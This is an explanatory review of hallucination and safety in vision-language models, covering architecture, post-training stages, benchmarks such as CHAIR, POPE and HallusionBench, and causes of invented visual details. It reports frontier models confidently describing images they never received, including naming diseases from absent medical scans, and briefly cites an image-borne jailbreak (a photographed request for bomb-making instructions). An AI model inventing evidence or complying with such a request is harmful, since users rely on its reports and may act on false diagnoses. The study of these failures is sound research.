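# Hallucination and safety in multimodal models after preference optimisation and reinforcement learning

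## How is a model that sees images built and post-trained?

A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images as input. A user can upload a photograph, a chart or a scanned letter and ask about it, and the model answers in text. "Multimodal model" is a broader term that also covers models that handle audio and video. Developers train a vision-language model in two phases. In pretraining, the model learns language, general knowledge and what things look like from enormous amounts of text and images. Post-training is all the training that follows, and it turns the model into an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and refuses some requests.

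After post-training, models that see images still describe things that are not in the picture, and they still go along with harmful requests that they would refuse if they came as text alone. Both faults are easier to understand with a rough idea of how a language model takes in a picture.

### From pixels to an answer

A user gives the model a photograph of a kitchen table with two red mugs to the left of a closed laptop and asks, "How many mugs are on the table?"

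A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token enters the model as a vector, a long list of numbers. An image has to be turned into vectors of the same kind, and the usual design does this with three parts in a row. *InternVL3.5* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025), on a family of open models from Shanghai AI Laboratory, calls this design "ViT–MLP–LLM". *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), on the open models of Alibaba's Qwen team, describes the same three parts under slightly different names.

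The first component, the vision encoder, cuts the picture into small square patches and computes a vector for each. A picture of 448 by 448 pixels, cut into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, gives 32 rows of 32 patches, or 1,024 vectors. The encoder has usually been trained separately beforehand to match pictures to their captions.

The encoder's vectors then pass through the connector, a small network that converts them into the language model's format and usually reduces their number. In Qwen3-VL, it merges each two-by-two block of neighbouring vectors into a single image token. InternVL3.5 reduces 1,024 vectors to 256 for each section of the image, and a faster variant reduces them to 64 for sections with little in them. Wang and colleagues report that the faster variant drops half of the image tokens and keeps nearly all of its benchmark performance, although this much compression might seem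 likely to lose small objects.

The language model then processes the image tokens and the question's tokens together as one sequence. (Qwen3-VL also adds features from three levels of the encoder to the first three layers of the language model, giving it a second source of fine visual detail.) The language model contains almost all of the system's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In the 8-billion version of InternVL3.5, the language model has 8.2 billion parameters and the encoder has 0.3 billion. In the largest version, the language model has 235 billion and the encoder has 5.5 billion.

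The answer comes out one token at a time. The model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, picks one, appends it to the sequence and repeats. Write $x$ for the text of the question, $v$ for the image and $y$ for the answer, with tokens $y_1, y_2, \ldots, y_T$. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$\pi(y \mid x, v) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x, v)$$

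Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the part of the answer the model has already written. If the model gives "Two" a probability of 0.8 as the first token and then "mugs" a probability of 0.5, the answer "Two mugs" has a probability of 0.4.

The image $v$ appears in every factor of that product, but the formula does not guarantee that it makes any difference. A model could produce the same probabilities with the photograph as without it, in which case $\pi(y \mid x, v)$ would simply equal $\pi(y \mid x)$. The second expression is the language prior: what the model would expect from the words alone. Visual grounding is the degree to which the answer depends on what is in the image. (Developers also use "grounding" for a narrower skill, drawing a box around the object that a phrase refers to. A model can be good at that and still lean on its language prior when it writes a description.)

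### The stages of training

A full course of training has four stages, and each relies on a different signal.

1. In pretraining, the signal is the next token of existing material: web pages, books, captions, documents with pictures in them.
2. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it is an example answer, which the model learns to reproduce token by token.
3. In preference optimisation, it is a comparison between two answers to the same prompt, a better one and a worse one; direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on such pairs without a separate model to score them.
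4. In reinforcement learning, it is a score for answers that the model has just written itself; group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) judges each answer against others that the model wrote for the same prompt.

Developers often insert distillation as well, in which a smaller model learns to match the outputs of a stronger one.

Developers are changing when they introduce images during pretraining. The Qwen team took an already trained language model and image encoder, froze both, and trained only the connector on about 67 billion tokens of captions, visual knowledge and text in images. It then trained all three parts together on roughly 2.1 trillion more tokens. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the report on a trillion-parameter open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, argues for introducing images earlier and in a smaller proportion. With the total number of text and image tokens held fixed,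 a model trained with 10% image data from the start scored 65.7 on reading text in images and 43.8 on visual reasoning. A model trained with 50% image data over the last fifth of training scored 61.5 and 39.0. Kimi K2.5 itself was built from a text model, however, so its own training did not include images from the start. According to *What Really Works for Universal Multimodal Embeddings* (2026), Alibaba's later Qwen3.5 was also pretrained jointly on images and text.

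The later stages differ in how much feedback the model gets on each answer. *Self-Boosting Vision-Language Models with Noisy Student On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) contrasts supervised fine-tuning, which gives a target at every token, with reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, where feedback is sparse and the model has to generate many answers to get it. A verifiable reward is one that a rule can compute, such as whether the final answer matches the known one. If a 200-word description contains one false sentence, a single score for the whole description does not identify it.

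Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example answers. *A Survey on Post-Training of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this objective cannot fully measure whether an answer is safe or faithful to the evidence. For instance, if the example says "two red mugs", then "three red mugs" matches it in two tokens out of three. Preference optimisation and reinforcement learning use comparisons and scores that can penalise the wrong count directly, which is the main reason to expect that they might reduce hallucination.

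### What counts as a failure

A visual hallucination is a statement about an image that the image does not support. For the kitchen photograph, "a spoon lies beside the mugs" is an object error, because there is no spoon. "The mugs are blue" is an attribute error, "the mugs stand to the right of the laptop" is a relation error, and "there are three mugs" is a count error.

Under this definition, whether a statement is a hallucination depends only on whether it matches the picture, not on how the model produced it. Suppose a model answers "red" only because red mugs were common in its training data. The answer is true of this photograph, so it is not a hallucination, even though it has no visual grounding. Given a photograph of green mugs, the model would still answer "red", and that would be a hallucination.

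Unsafe behaviour includes complying with a harmful request, such as when a user photographs a handwritten demand for bomb-making instructions and types "please answer this". It also includes missing a danger that only the image shows. For example, a user might send a picture of a bottle of bleach next to a bottle of ammonia and ask whether mixing the two makes a stronger cleaner. The text names no chemical, but answering yes could expose the user to toxic gas. Hallucination is a safety problem in this case, because a model that misreads the labels will give bad advice however carefully it was trained to refuse.

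The remaining case is over-refusal, which means refusing a harmless request, such as a question about how to sharpen the kitchen knife in a photograph. It belongs in the definition because a model that refuses everything would never give a harmful answer, so a low rate of harmful answers means little without the rate of over-refusal.

### What developers disclose

Companies and institutes that release a model's weights (its parameters) for anyone to download usually also publish a technical report. These reports differ on how many of the four stages a model needs. *MOSS-VL Technical Report* (2026) ends training with supervised learning and states that neither of its two post-training stages uses reinforcement learning. *LoopVL* (2026) adds a small amount of reinforcement learning on images; the supervised stage used about 2,800 times as many tokens.

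| Model | Source | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference optimisation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, 2 to 235 billion parameters | *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* | about 1.2 million samples, a third of them text only | no separate stage | about 30,000 text and image queries with checkable answers, then a broader stage |
| InternVL3.5, 1 to 241 billion parameters | Wang and colleagues | about 56 million samples | about 200,000 pairs | about 70,000 queries |
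| LoopVL | *LoopVL* | 16.81 billion tokens | no separate stage | 0.006 billion tokens |
| MOSS-VL | *MOSS-VL Technical Report* | 7.6 million samples, then a shorter stage for live video | none | none |

For the reasoning examples in Qwen3-VL's supervised stage, the Qwen team discarded every image-based mathematics problem that a text model could solve without the image. The distillation stage used only text, but *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* reports that it improved reasoning on image tasks too. Reinforcement learning came last, in two parts. The first used tasks whose answers a rule or a program can check. The second covered everyday tasks such as captioning and document reading, scored by a mixture of rules and judge models (other AI models that grade an answer against a reference). It also had the model count objects in counter-intuitive pictures and read clocks that show awkward times,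 to counter what the team calls flawed "knowledge priors" from supervised fine-tuning. This was an explicit attempt to train against the language prior, in models of up to 235 billion parameters, but the team does not report how much of the final model's accuracy came from it.

InternVL3.5 is the clearest documented case of the full sequence. Wang and colleagues start with preference optimisation, which includes DPO, because it can reuse existing answers and so takes little compute. They call this step "offline reinforcement learning", which can confuse readers who move between papers. They then apply a method close to GRPO to questions that the model got right between 20% and 80% of the time. Both steps aim at reasoning, and Wang and colleagues report that even after both, their models still have trouble with HallusionBench, a test of whether models misread images. The largest scored 57.3,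 against 65.4 for the open model GLM-4.5V, which has fewer than half as many parameters.

Moonshot AI used no images in the supervised stage of training Kimi K2.5, because early trials that included them had produced much worse results on visual tasks. *Kimi K2.5* reports that after this stage "visual inputs are sometimes ignored". To correct this, the company used reinforcement learning on tasks that cannot be solved without seeing the image: locating and counting objects, reading charts and documents, and answering science problems that depend on a figure. Accuracy on four image benchmarks kept rising during this training. The report gives no count of how often the model ignored images before and after, so the evidence that the training fixed the problem is indirect.

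Reinforcement learning can also weaken abilities that it does not train. *GLM-5V-Turbo* (2026), from Z.ai and Tsinghua University, describes joint reinforcement learning on more than 30 kinds of task, which improved on the supervised model by 4.8% at finding the object that a phrase describes and by 7.7% at understanding charts. The developers also found that abilities outside those tasks sometimes declined. Refusing harmful requests or admitting that an image is unreadable could decline in the same way if it is not among the trained tasks, but the developers do not say whether they checked for this.

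The open reports contain little about safety. The Qwen team says that it discarded training examples that could generate harmful content, but neither it nor Wang and colleagues describe a separate safety stage for images. An outsider cannot tell whether the teams skipped such training or did not report it. The survey *Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference* lists truthfulness and safety among the problems of multimodal models that remain "insufficiently addressed".

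Closed laboratories publish much less about how they train their models. A table by Wang and colleagues comparing their models with GPT-5 gives the number of parameters for every open model but only a dash for GPT-5. Details such as the number of image preference pairs, or the rule that scored an answer about a photograph, are even harder to find. Researchers can measure how often a closed model hallucinates or complies with harmful requests, but they cannot remove one training stage and see what changes. Those experiments require open models, and most published ones use small models with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

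## How is visual hallucination measured, and what do the scores miss?

Researchers measure visual hallucination in three main ways. They count the invented objects in a model's description of an image, ask the model yes/no questions about whether an object is present, or ask it broader questions and have a judge score the answers. The best-known tests date from 2018 to 2023, when models were much weaker, but papers from 2026 still report scores on most of them.

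### Counting invented objects

The oldest test is CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues introduced in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018). It has an object-level and a sentence-level version:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{invented objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}} \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with an invented object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

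If a caption of a street scene names eight objects, and two of them, a bicycle and a traffic light, are not in the picture, its object-level CHAIR score is 2/8, or 25%. A shorter caption that names four objects, all in the picture, scores 0%, but it tells the reader less than the longer caption, which got six objects right. Which caption is better depends on the reader. Rohrbach and colleagues cite a study of visually impaired people, some of whom cared more about coverage and others more about correctness.

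The counting is crude. A program looks for words that match a list of 80 kinds of object, with synonyms, and checks them against the labels and human captions in COCO, a large collection of annotated photographs. It misses invented objects that are not on the list, such as candles, and errors in colour, number or position.

CHAIR also depends heavily on caption length. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, gave five models two nearly equivalent prompts. When the prompt changed from "Generate a short caption of the image" to "Provide a brief description of the given image", the CHAIR score of LLaVA, an early open model, rose from 10.5% to 18.8%, and its captions grew from 64 words to 91. InstructBLIP scored 2.5% on the second prompt with captions of under eight words. So if a training method halves a model's CHAIR score, the model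 may identify objects more accurately, or it may have learned to mention only objects it identifies with high confidence. Counting the real objects that the captions still mention would help distinguish the two, but CHAIR doesn't include that count.

The 2018 paper also tested captioning models trained with reinforcement learning to maximise CIDEr, a standard measure of how closely a caption resembles human ones. This training often made the models invent more objects. For one model, CIDEr rose from 107.6 to 117.2, while the share of captions with an invented object rose from 8.4% to 13.6%.

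CHAIR is still in use. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) applies it to descriptions of up to 512 tokens. Many papers on preference optimisation use Object HalBench, which makes the same count on long, detailed descriptions, but they do not all run the same version. *Aligning with Your Own Voice* (2026) samples 500 COCO images and uses one prompt. *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (2025) describes a set of 300 images. *RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) uses eight prompts to make the scores more stable.

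*RLHF-V* also has the clearest comparison I know of between object counting and human judgement.

Yu and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model on 1,400 human corrections and compared it with GPT-4V, OpenAI's frontier model at the time. On Object HalBench, 12.2% of their model's descriptions contained an invented object, against 13.6% of GPT-4V's. But when human annotators marked errors of every kind in 146 answers, they found errors in 55.5% of the smaller model's answers and 45.9% of GPT-4V's. The two models were very similar on object errors, and the smaller one did better on positions and only slightly worse on numbers. Most of the gap therefore probably came from other errors, such as wrong attributes or actions, which Object HalBench does not count.

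### Asking whether an object is there

Li and colleagues designed POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) so that caption length would not affect the score. The tester shows the model a photograph and asks questions such as "Is there a car in the image?" The usual version has 500 COCO photographs with six questions each, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent. The absent objects are chosen at random, from the most common objects in the dataset, or from the objects that most often appear alongside those in the picture. Questions of the last kind, called the "adversarial" split, are the hardest. For example, the tester might ask about a refrigerator when the photograph shows a kitchen without one.

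Papers usually report F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's yes answers that are right) with recall (the share of objects in the image for which it answers yes). A model that always answers yes gets an F1 of 67%. In the original tests, LLaVA answered yes to 95% of the random questions and got an F1 of 69%.

These scores also depend on how cautious a model is about saying yes. *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) tested 17 open models, including InternVL2.5-26B and a version of it with additional preference optimisation. On corrected labels, the additional training reduced the number of real objects the model missed from 12 to 3, out of about 1,180, but raised the number of absent objects it reported from 215 to 319, out of about 1,550. The model had become more likely to say yes, and its F1 fell from 91.3% to 88.2%. A model that became more likely to say no would report fewer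 absent objects and miss more real ones, even if its ability to recognise objects had not changed.

Neuhaus and Hein corrected the original labels because many were wrong. Two people re-examined all 500 photographs. They found that 9.3% of the "yes" labels were wrong, such as a scooter labelled "motorcycle" or parsley labelled "broccoli", and another 13.8% were ambiguous. Of the "no" labels, 1.7% were wrong and 4.3% were ambiguous. The ambiguous cases include whether a teddy bear counts as a bear. With the corrected labels and without the ambiguous questions, InternVL2.5-26B dropped from first place to tenth.

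Given these percentages, a model that never made a mistake would score between 84% and 94% accuracy on the adversarial split, depending on how many of its answers to the ambiguous questions matched the labels. *SHIELD* (2025) reports 85.3% for Qwen2-VL, 85.6% for Qwen2.5-VL and 86.2% for Qwen3-VL, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters. These scores are already in that range, so the original labels cannot show how much the models improved from one generation to the next, even though the models still make mistakes. In *SpecLook* (2026), the system answered some POPE questions after a single look at the image, and 234 of those answers were marked wrong. Under the corrected labels, 137 of the 234 were right, 41 were removed as ambiguous, and 56 were real mistakes.

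Evaluation code can misread even a yes-or-no answer. Some code compares the scores that the model gives to two tokens, "yes" and "no", instead of reading the model's text. *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (Jayakumar and Thilak, 2026) found that one such program compares two tokens that LLaVA-1.5-7B never produces. The model answers with capitalised versions that begin with a space, which are separate entries in its vocabulary. On POPE's adversarial split, the faulty comparison gave an F1 of 76.1%, and a correct one gave 82.2% for the same answers.

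That 6.1-point difference is larger than the adversarial gain claimed in five of the six hallucination papers in their survey. The six papers don't describe how the answers were extracted, so Jayakumar and Thilak could not tell whether this mistake affected any of the results. The adversarial scores for the unmodified LLaVA-1.5-7B also vary across the papers, from 73.5% to 82.1%. A gain of one or two points on POPE is hard to interpret unless both models were measured with the same code and settings.

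### Judging open answers

Sun, Shen and colleagues built MMHal-Bench for *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (2023), an early attempt to train a vision-language model with reinforcement learning from human feedback. The benchmark's 96 open questions are of eight types, including counting, comparison and spatial relations, so they cover more than the presence of objects. GPT-4 marks each answer against a human-written answer and a list of objects in the picture.

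GPT-4 judges the answers without seeing the picture, so if a model correctly mentions a clock that the written reference answer leaves out, GPT-4 cannot tell that the clock is real. Sun and colleagues reported that the scores agree well with human evaluation. Yu and colleagues, however, concluded that GPT-4 could not reliably detect hallucinations from such incomplete text, and used human annotators to detect them instead. *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (2024) describes a manual check that disagreed with about 20% of the scores examined. Some answers with hallucinations had passed, and some valid answers had failed. Its solution was to have GPT-4o judge the answers with the image in view.

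MMHal-Bench scores from 2023 and 2026 may come from different judges. OpenAI has deprecated the version of GPT-4 that the benchmark originally used, so *SHIELD* had to rescore its baseline with a newer one, and *CHASD* (2026) uses GPT-4o. The benchmark also has only 96 questions, so a single answer changes the hallucination rate by about one percentage point.

*HallusionBench* is a better test of whether the answer depends on the image. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2023) wrote 1,129 yes/no questions about 346 images, 181 of which they edited by hand. GPT-4 checks each reply against the correct answer. Editing a chart or a map can change the right answer to the same question from yes to no, so a model that answers from memory will get one version wrong. The strictest measure, question-pair accuracy, gives credit for a question only if the model answers it correctly for every version of the image.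 GPT-4V scored 31.4%, and the other 14 models scored below 16%. Developers still used the benchmark in 2025, when the InternVL3.5 team reported that its models had difficulty with it.

### Asking about an image that is not there

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford University study, tested frontier models by asking about images that were not supplied. Its test, Phantom-0, consists of 200 open questions in 20 categories, sent as plain text. One question is "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" A model should reply that it has received no image. A confident description of the missing image counts as a mirage.

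Every frontier model that Asadi and colleagues tested, including GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages, or descriptions of images it had not been given, in more than 60% of cases on average. When they added a common type of evaluation instruction, telling the model to base its statements on the visual evidence, the rate rose to between 90% and 100% for most models. Gemini-3-Pro invented details as specific as a Texas licence plate and a count of 98 people in a crowd. Asked to identify the tissue on a missing microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

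In a separate experiment, Gemini-3-Pro was asked to diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, with no image attached. It named a disease more often than it answered "normal" or "no diagnosis", and the diseases included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. The model was told there was one attachment and asked for a final diagnosis, which pushes it towards naming a disease. But a patient whose upload fails could easily send a very similar message.

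The exact rates deserve some caution. GPT-5 judged the answers, and its instructions were to check whether an answer mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty. Every other answer counted as a mirage, whether or not it described anything visual. The models also ran through their programming interfaces with no system prompt. In the ordinary chat applications mirages were less frequent, although a line such as "Number of attachments: 1" brought them back to similar rates. And the models date from 2025, so the rates may not hold for their successors. Asadi and colleagues did find that the newest version of a model sometimes had a higher rate than older ones, so progress on other tasks is no guarantee of improvement here. (Whether training can teach a model to decline when the image is missing is the subject of a later section.)

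### Passing a visual test without the pictures

The same study also removed the images from six established benchmarks, three medical and three general, and gave the questions to Gemini-3-Pro, Gemini-2.5-Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. On average the models kept 70% to 80% of the accuracy they had with images. Asadi and colleagues call this ratio the mirage score:

$$\text{mirage score} = \frac{\text{accuracy without images}}{\text{accuracy with images}}$$

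Multiple-choice tests inflate the mirage score, because a model can get some questions right by guessing. A model that scores 60% with images and 45% without them on four-option questions has a mirage score of 45/60, or 75%. Subtracting the 25% expected from random guessing from both figures gives 20/35, or 57%. The distortion is greater on yes/no questions, where a model that scores 70% with images and guesses at random without them has a mirage score of 50/70, or 71%.

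Asadi and colleagues give enough detail to apply this correction to three models on two medical benchmarks, MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM. Questions in both have five options, so chance accuracy is 20%.

| Benchmark | Model | Without images | With images | Mirage score | After subtracting chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 71% | 57% |
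| MicroVQA | Gemini-3-Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 47% | 25% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 75% | 64% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini-3-Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 49% | 31% |

For GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, more than half of the above-chance performance remains without any image, which is still a serious problem for a visual test. The share is much smaller for Gemini-3-Pro, but the correction for chance assumes that a model always picks an option, so its corrected figures are too low if it sometimes declined to answer. On MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini-3-Pro got 37.9% without images and gained 39.9 points with them. This seems to conflict with a headline claim of the study, that accuracy without images exceeded the gain from adding them for every model on every benchmark. The without-image counts come from a later step of the study and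 may reflect a different run from the one behind the claim.

A model can answer some questions correctly without using the image, because the wording gives away the answer or the diagnosis is common. The benchmark may also have been in the pretraining data, since naming the dataset in the prompt raised Gemini-3-Pro's accuracy without images. To test how much such patterns could raise scores, Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On the held-out test, it beat every frontier model they compared it with, and the average radiologist by more than 10%. This was not a fair comparison of X-ray reading, because the radiologists had not studied 100,000 questions from the same source. But it shows that a high score on ReXVQA does not prove that a model can read X-rays.

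Benchmark designers often look for questions that a model can answer without the image by telling it that the image is missing and asking it to guess. GPT-5.1 did worse under that instruction than when it received the same questions with no mention of the missing image. Its score dropped on all three benchmarks tried, and in 23 of the 30 subjects in MMMU-Pro, a test of college-level subjects. A filter based on guessing would therefore miss some questions that a model can answer without the image. Asadi and colleagues suspect that the model works in a different mode when it behaves as if an image were present. They may be right, but they compared the two conditions on only one model, and the guessing instruction also asked for a written reason, which may explain part of the drop.

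Their own filter, B-Clean, gives the models no such warning. It removes every question that at least one of the models under comparison answered correctly without the image, then tests all of them, with images, on the remaining questions. Applied to GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-3-Pro, it removed 74% to 77% of the questions in three benchmarks. Lucky guesses could account for much of that. If three models guessed independently at random on five-option questions, at least one would be right on 49% of them, and B-Clean would remove all of those. The remaining questions are also disproportionately ones on which the models' first guess is wrong, so the filtered set is harder than the original. Asadi and colleagues therefore recommend B-Clean only for comparing the models that took part in the filtering.

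### Do models ignore the images they do receive?

The Stanford results are strong evidence that models can pass benchmarks without seeing the images, but much weaker evidence that models ignore images when they have them. A doctor might be able to guess a diagnosis from the patient's age and symptoms and still look carefully at the scan. Asadi and colleagues say explicitly that they do not claim models never use images.

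The filtered MMMU-Pro results show models using images. With the pictures, the three models scored between 67% and 73% on questions that none of them had answered correctly without them. On MicroVQA, the same procedure gave scores of 15% to 23%, close to the 20% expected from chance, so the pictures seem to have helped very little. However, selecting questions that every model failed without the pictures also selects any with faulty answer keys, which may have lowered the scores.

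Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked inside two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B, for signs that an answer did not depend on the image. They ran each question with and without its image. They labelled the answer given with the image as mirage-like if it agreed with the answer given without the image and was similarly worded, and as not mirage-like if the model said it could not answer without the image. They then trained probes, small classifiers that try to predict this label from the model's internal activations while it has the image.

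The study paired rephrasings of the same question about the same picture that had received opposite labels, to stop the probes from simply learning which topics go with which label. Simple linear probes were then right 57% to 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier given only the text of the answers was right 45% to 67% of the time. The probes scored higher in each comparison, but sometimes only slightly. On MedXpertQA, one of the probes on Ovis scored 68.0% and the text classifier 66.7%. The highest probe scores are also somewhat inflated, because they come from whichever attention component did best on the test data.

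A probe on the difference between activations with and without the picture did much better, reaching 97% in one case. But the labels come from comparing those same two runs, so this probe has a large advantage, and it cannot be used on a single answer.

The labels are the main weakness. A model that uses the X-ray to identify pneumonia will still be labelled mirage-like if it would have given the same answer without the image. The probes may therefore be detecting questions where the image made no difference to the answer, rather than cases where the model did not use the image. Ben-Levi and colleagues call their labels heuristic and their evidence correlational.

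Ben-Levi and colleagues also suggest that the model produces some mirages from the wording alone and others by forming an internal representation of a picture that does not exist. Their evidence is that the probes worked best on VQA-RAD, a set of short radiology questions, where the question text on average lowered Ovis's probability of the right answer. On MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA, the text raised it. If the model is not getting its answers from the words, it may be inventing visual content. To test this, researchers would have to alter the suspected representations and see whether the answers change, which Ben-Levi and colleagues leave to future work.

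## Why do models describe things that are not in the image?

Suppose a model describes a photograph of two red mugs and adds a spoon that isn't there. The vision encoder may have represented a reflection on the table as something like a spoon. The language model may have assigned a high probability to "spoon" because mugs and spoons often appear together. The training examples may have mentioned so many tiny objects that the model learned to guess at them. The spoon may also have come late in a long description, when the model was drawing mostly on its own earlier words. Researchers have some evidence for all four causes, and several can contribute to the same error.

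### Details that the encoder loses

Many open models use an encoder derived from CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match pictures to captions. Captions name the main objects and omit most other details, so this training does little to make CLIP represent details such as the number of windows in a building. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) lists this focus on salient objects as one source of hallucination and low resolution as another. LLaVA processed every picture at 224 by 224 pixels, and LLaVA-1.5 at 336 by 336.

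*Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) describes a way to find images that CLIP confuses. The researchers searched two large collections for pairs of images whose CLIP vectors were nearly identical (similarity above 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) but whose vectors from DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without captions, were clearly different (similarity below 0.6). The images in each pair differ in some visible way that their CLIP vectors barely reflect.

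Researchers can test whether the image encoder contributes to hallucination by replacing it. *Investigating and Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Pretrained Vision-Language (CLIP) Models* (2024) reports that CLIP often failed to reject captions that mentioned absent objects. Retraining CLIP on such captions improved it, and LLaVA invented fewer objects when it used the improved version.

The encoder is not the whole explanation. In *A Comprehensive Analysis for Visual Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), CLIP matched objects to images from POPE's random split with 83.33% accuracy, while LLaVA, which uses CLIP as its encoder, scored 91.33%. CLIP compresses each image into a single vector for matching, but LLaVA receives a vector for every patch, so some details that CLIP's matching misses still reach the language model. *Do Vision Encoders Truly Explain Object Hallucination?*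 (2025) also disputes earlier work that blamed the encoder because CLIP's matching score was poor at detecting invented objects.

### Expectations that outweigh the picture

When the visual evidence is weak, a strong expectation can decide the answer. Suppose 70% of kitchen photographs with mugs also contain a spoon, and one such photograph has a blurry patch on the table that is twice as likely to appear if there is no spoon. The odds of a spoon are 7:3 multiplied by 1:2, or 7:6, so "spoon" is still the better guess at 54%. If the image were sharp, and what it showed were 20 times as likely without a spoon, the probability would fall to 10%. A language model doesn't carry out this calculation explicitly, but the example shows why a poor encoder and a strong language prior cause more errors together than either does alone.

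*Rethinking Visual Dependency in Long-Context Reasoning for Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) tested how the prior grows with the amount of text. As the researchers added text around questions about images, accuracy declined, by about 28% for the open model DeepSeek-VL. When they replaced the images with plain white or black ones, most models did better as the text grew, which shows that longer text gives a model more clues for guessing which objects are likely to be present. The decline in accuracy alone would not show that models were neglecting the image, because long inputs make many tasks harder.

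A model's own reasoning can also supply clues that are not in the image. In *Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs* (2026), models that received no visual information still wrote detailed spatial reasoning when prompted to think step by step. One model invented coordinates and reasoned that caves are usually below trees.

### Training answers with too much detail

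If an example answer in supervised fine-tuning mentions a teaspoon that the model cannot make out in the image, the model can only learn to predict "teaspoon" from the surrounding words. It may then learn to add plausible small objects to other descriptions.

*Bridging the Visual Gap* (2024) hypothesises that models hallucinate more when they are trained on captions containing details they cannot perceive. This is based partly on earlier research, which found that training a model on facts it did not already know could increase hallucination. The proposed remedy, KnowAda, adapts the training captions to each model by simplifying the details it cannot perceive. The researchers report that models trained on these captions hallucinate little and still write rich descriptions. They were right to measure both, because simpler captions also teach a model to write less, which would reduce hallucination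 even if the hypothesis were wrong.

The Qwen team says supervised fine-tuning gave Qwen3-VL flawed "knowledge priors", which fits this account. But this cause has the least direct evidence of the four, especially for recent models.

### Fading attention in long answers

Models tend to invent objects late in their answers. *Evaluation and Analysis of Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) found more hallucination with a limit of 1,024 tokens than with a limit of 128, and a manual check found most of it towards the end of the answers, though with exceptions. *Mitigating Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Model via Hallucination-targeted Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) also shows LLaVA-1.5-7B's CHAIR score rising with the length limit.

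The usual explanation is that the model stops paying attention to the image. Attention here means the weight the model gives each earlier token when it writes a new one, which determines how much that earlier token contributes to the next step. The weights add up to one, so more weight on the text leaves less for the image. If a model spread its attention evenly over 256 image tokens and 50 text tokens, the image would get 84%. After another 500 tokens of text, it would get 32%. Real attention is far from even, but the same trade-off applies.

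*Correcting Visual Blur Induced by Attention Distraction to Reduce Hallucinations* (2026) measured the decline in attention to the image over the course of an answer and found that the 30% of tokens with the least attention to the image were noticeably more likely to be hallucinated. But these tokens tend to come late in an answer, so something else that goes wrong there could also explain the result. *Dismantling Pathological Shortcuts* (2026) compared 1,000 faithful and 1,000 hallucinated samples from LLaVA-1.5-7B and found that the hallucinated ones did not have less total attention to the image. It attributes the hallucinations to a small number of attention components.

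Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, suggest that models invent things when they run out of real ones to mention. They studied LLaVA-1.5-7B and two other early models on 500 photographs. Hallucinations came earlier in the description when they cropped each photograph to about a third of its area, and also when they put two sentences about the picture into the prompt and asked for other details. In both cases the model had fewer recognisable objects left to describe, but its answer still had to sound complete.

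This is a good explanation of why hallucination increases with length, although a cropped image may also be harder to interpret from the first sentence. Zheng and colleagues also found that the model tended to invent the same objects when describing the same photograph, which random late errors would not produce. They used five different prompts for each photograph, and on average only 30% of the invented objects appeared in just one of the five answers.

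Other researchers have changed the attention weights directly. *Causally-Grounded Dual-Path Attention Intervention for Object Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs* (2025) treats the results as evidence that attention causally controls hallucination. The results show that attention can affect the answer, but not that a lack of it caused the original error. *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (2026) proposes that the cause is instead the attention models waste on the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). If so, moving attention from the system prompt to the image or the user's text should work better than only increasing attention to the image.

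### Comparing each word with and without the image

Attention weights show where a model takes information from, but not whether the information changed the next word. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?*, a study from September 2026, measured that more directly. They ran the model twice at every step, once normally and once with the image features set to zero, and compared the probability of each candidate word $w$:

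$$\Delta_t(w) = \log P(w \mid \text{text so far, image}) - \log P(w \mid \text{text so far, no image})$$

If "mugs" has a probability of 0.5 with the image and 0.05 without it, its score is log 10, or 2.3. If "of" in "a pair of mugs" has nearly the same probability with and without the image, its score is close to zero.

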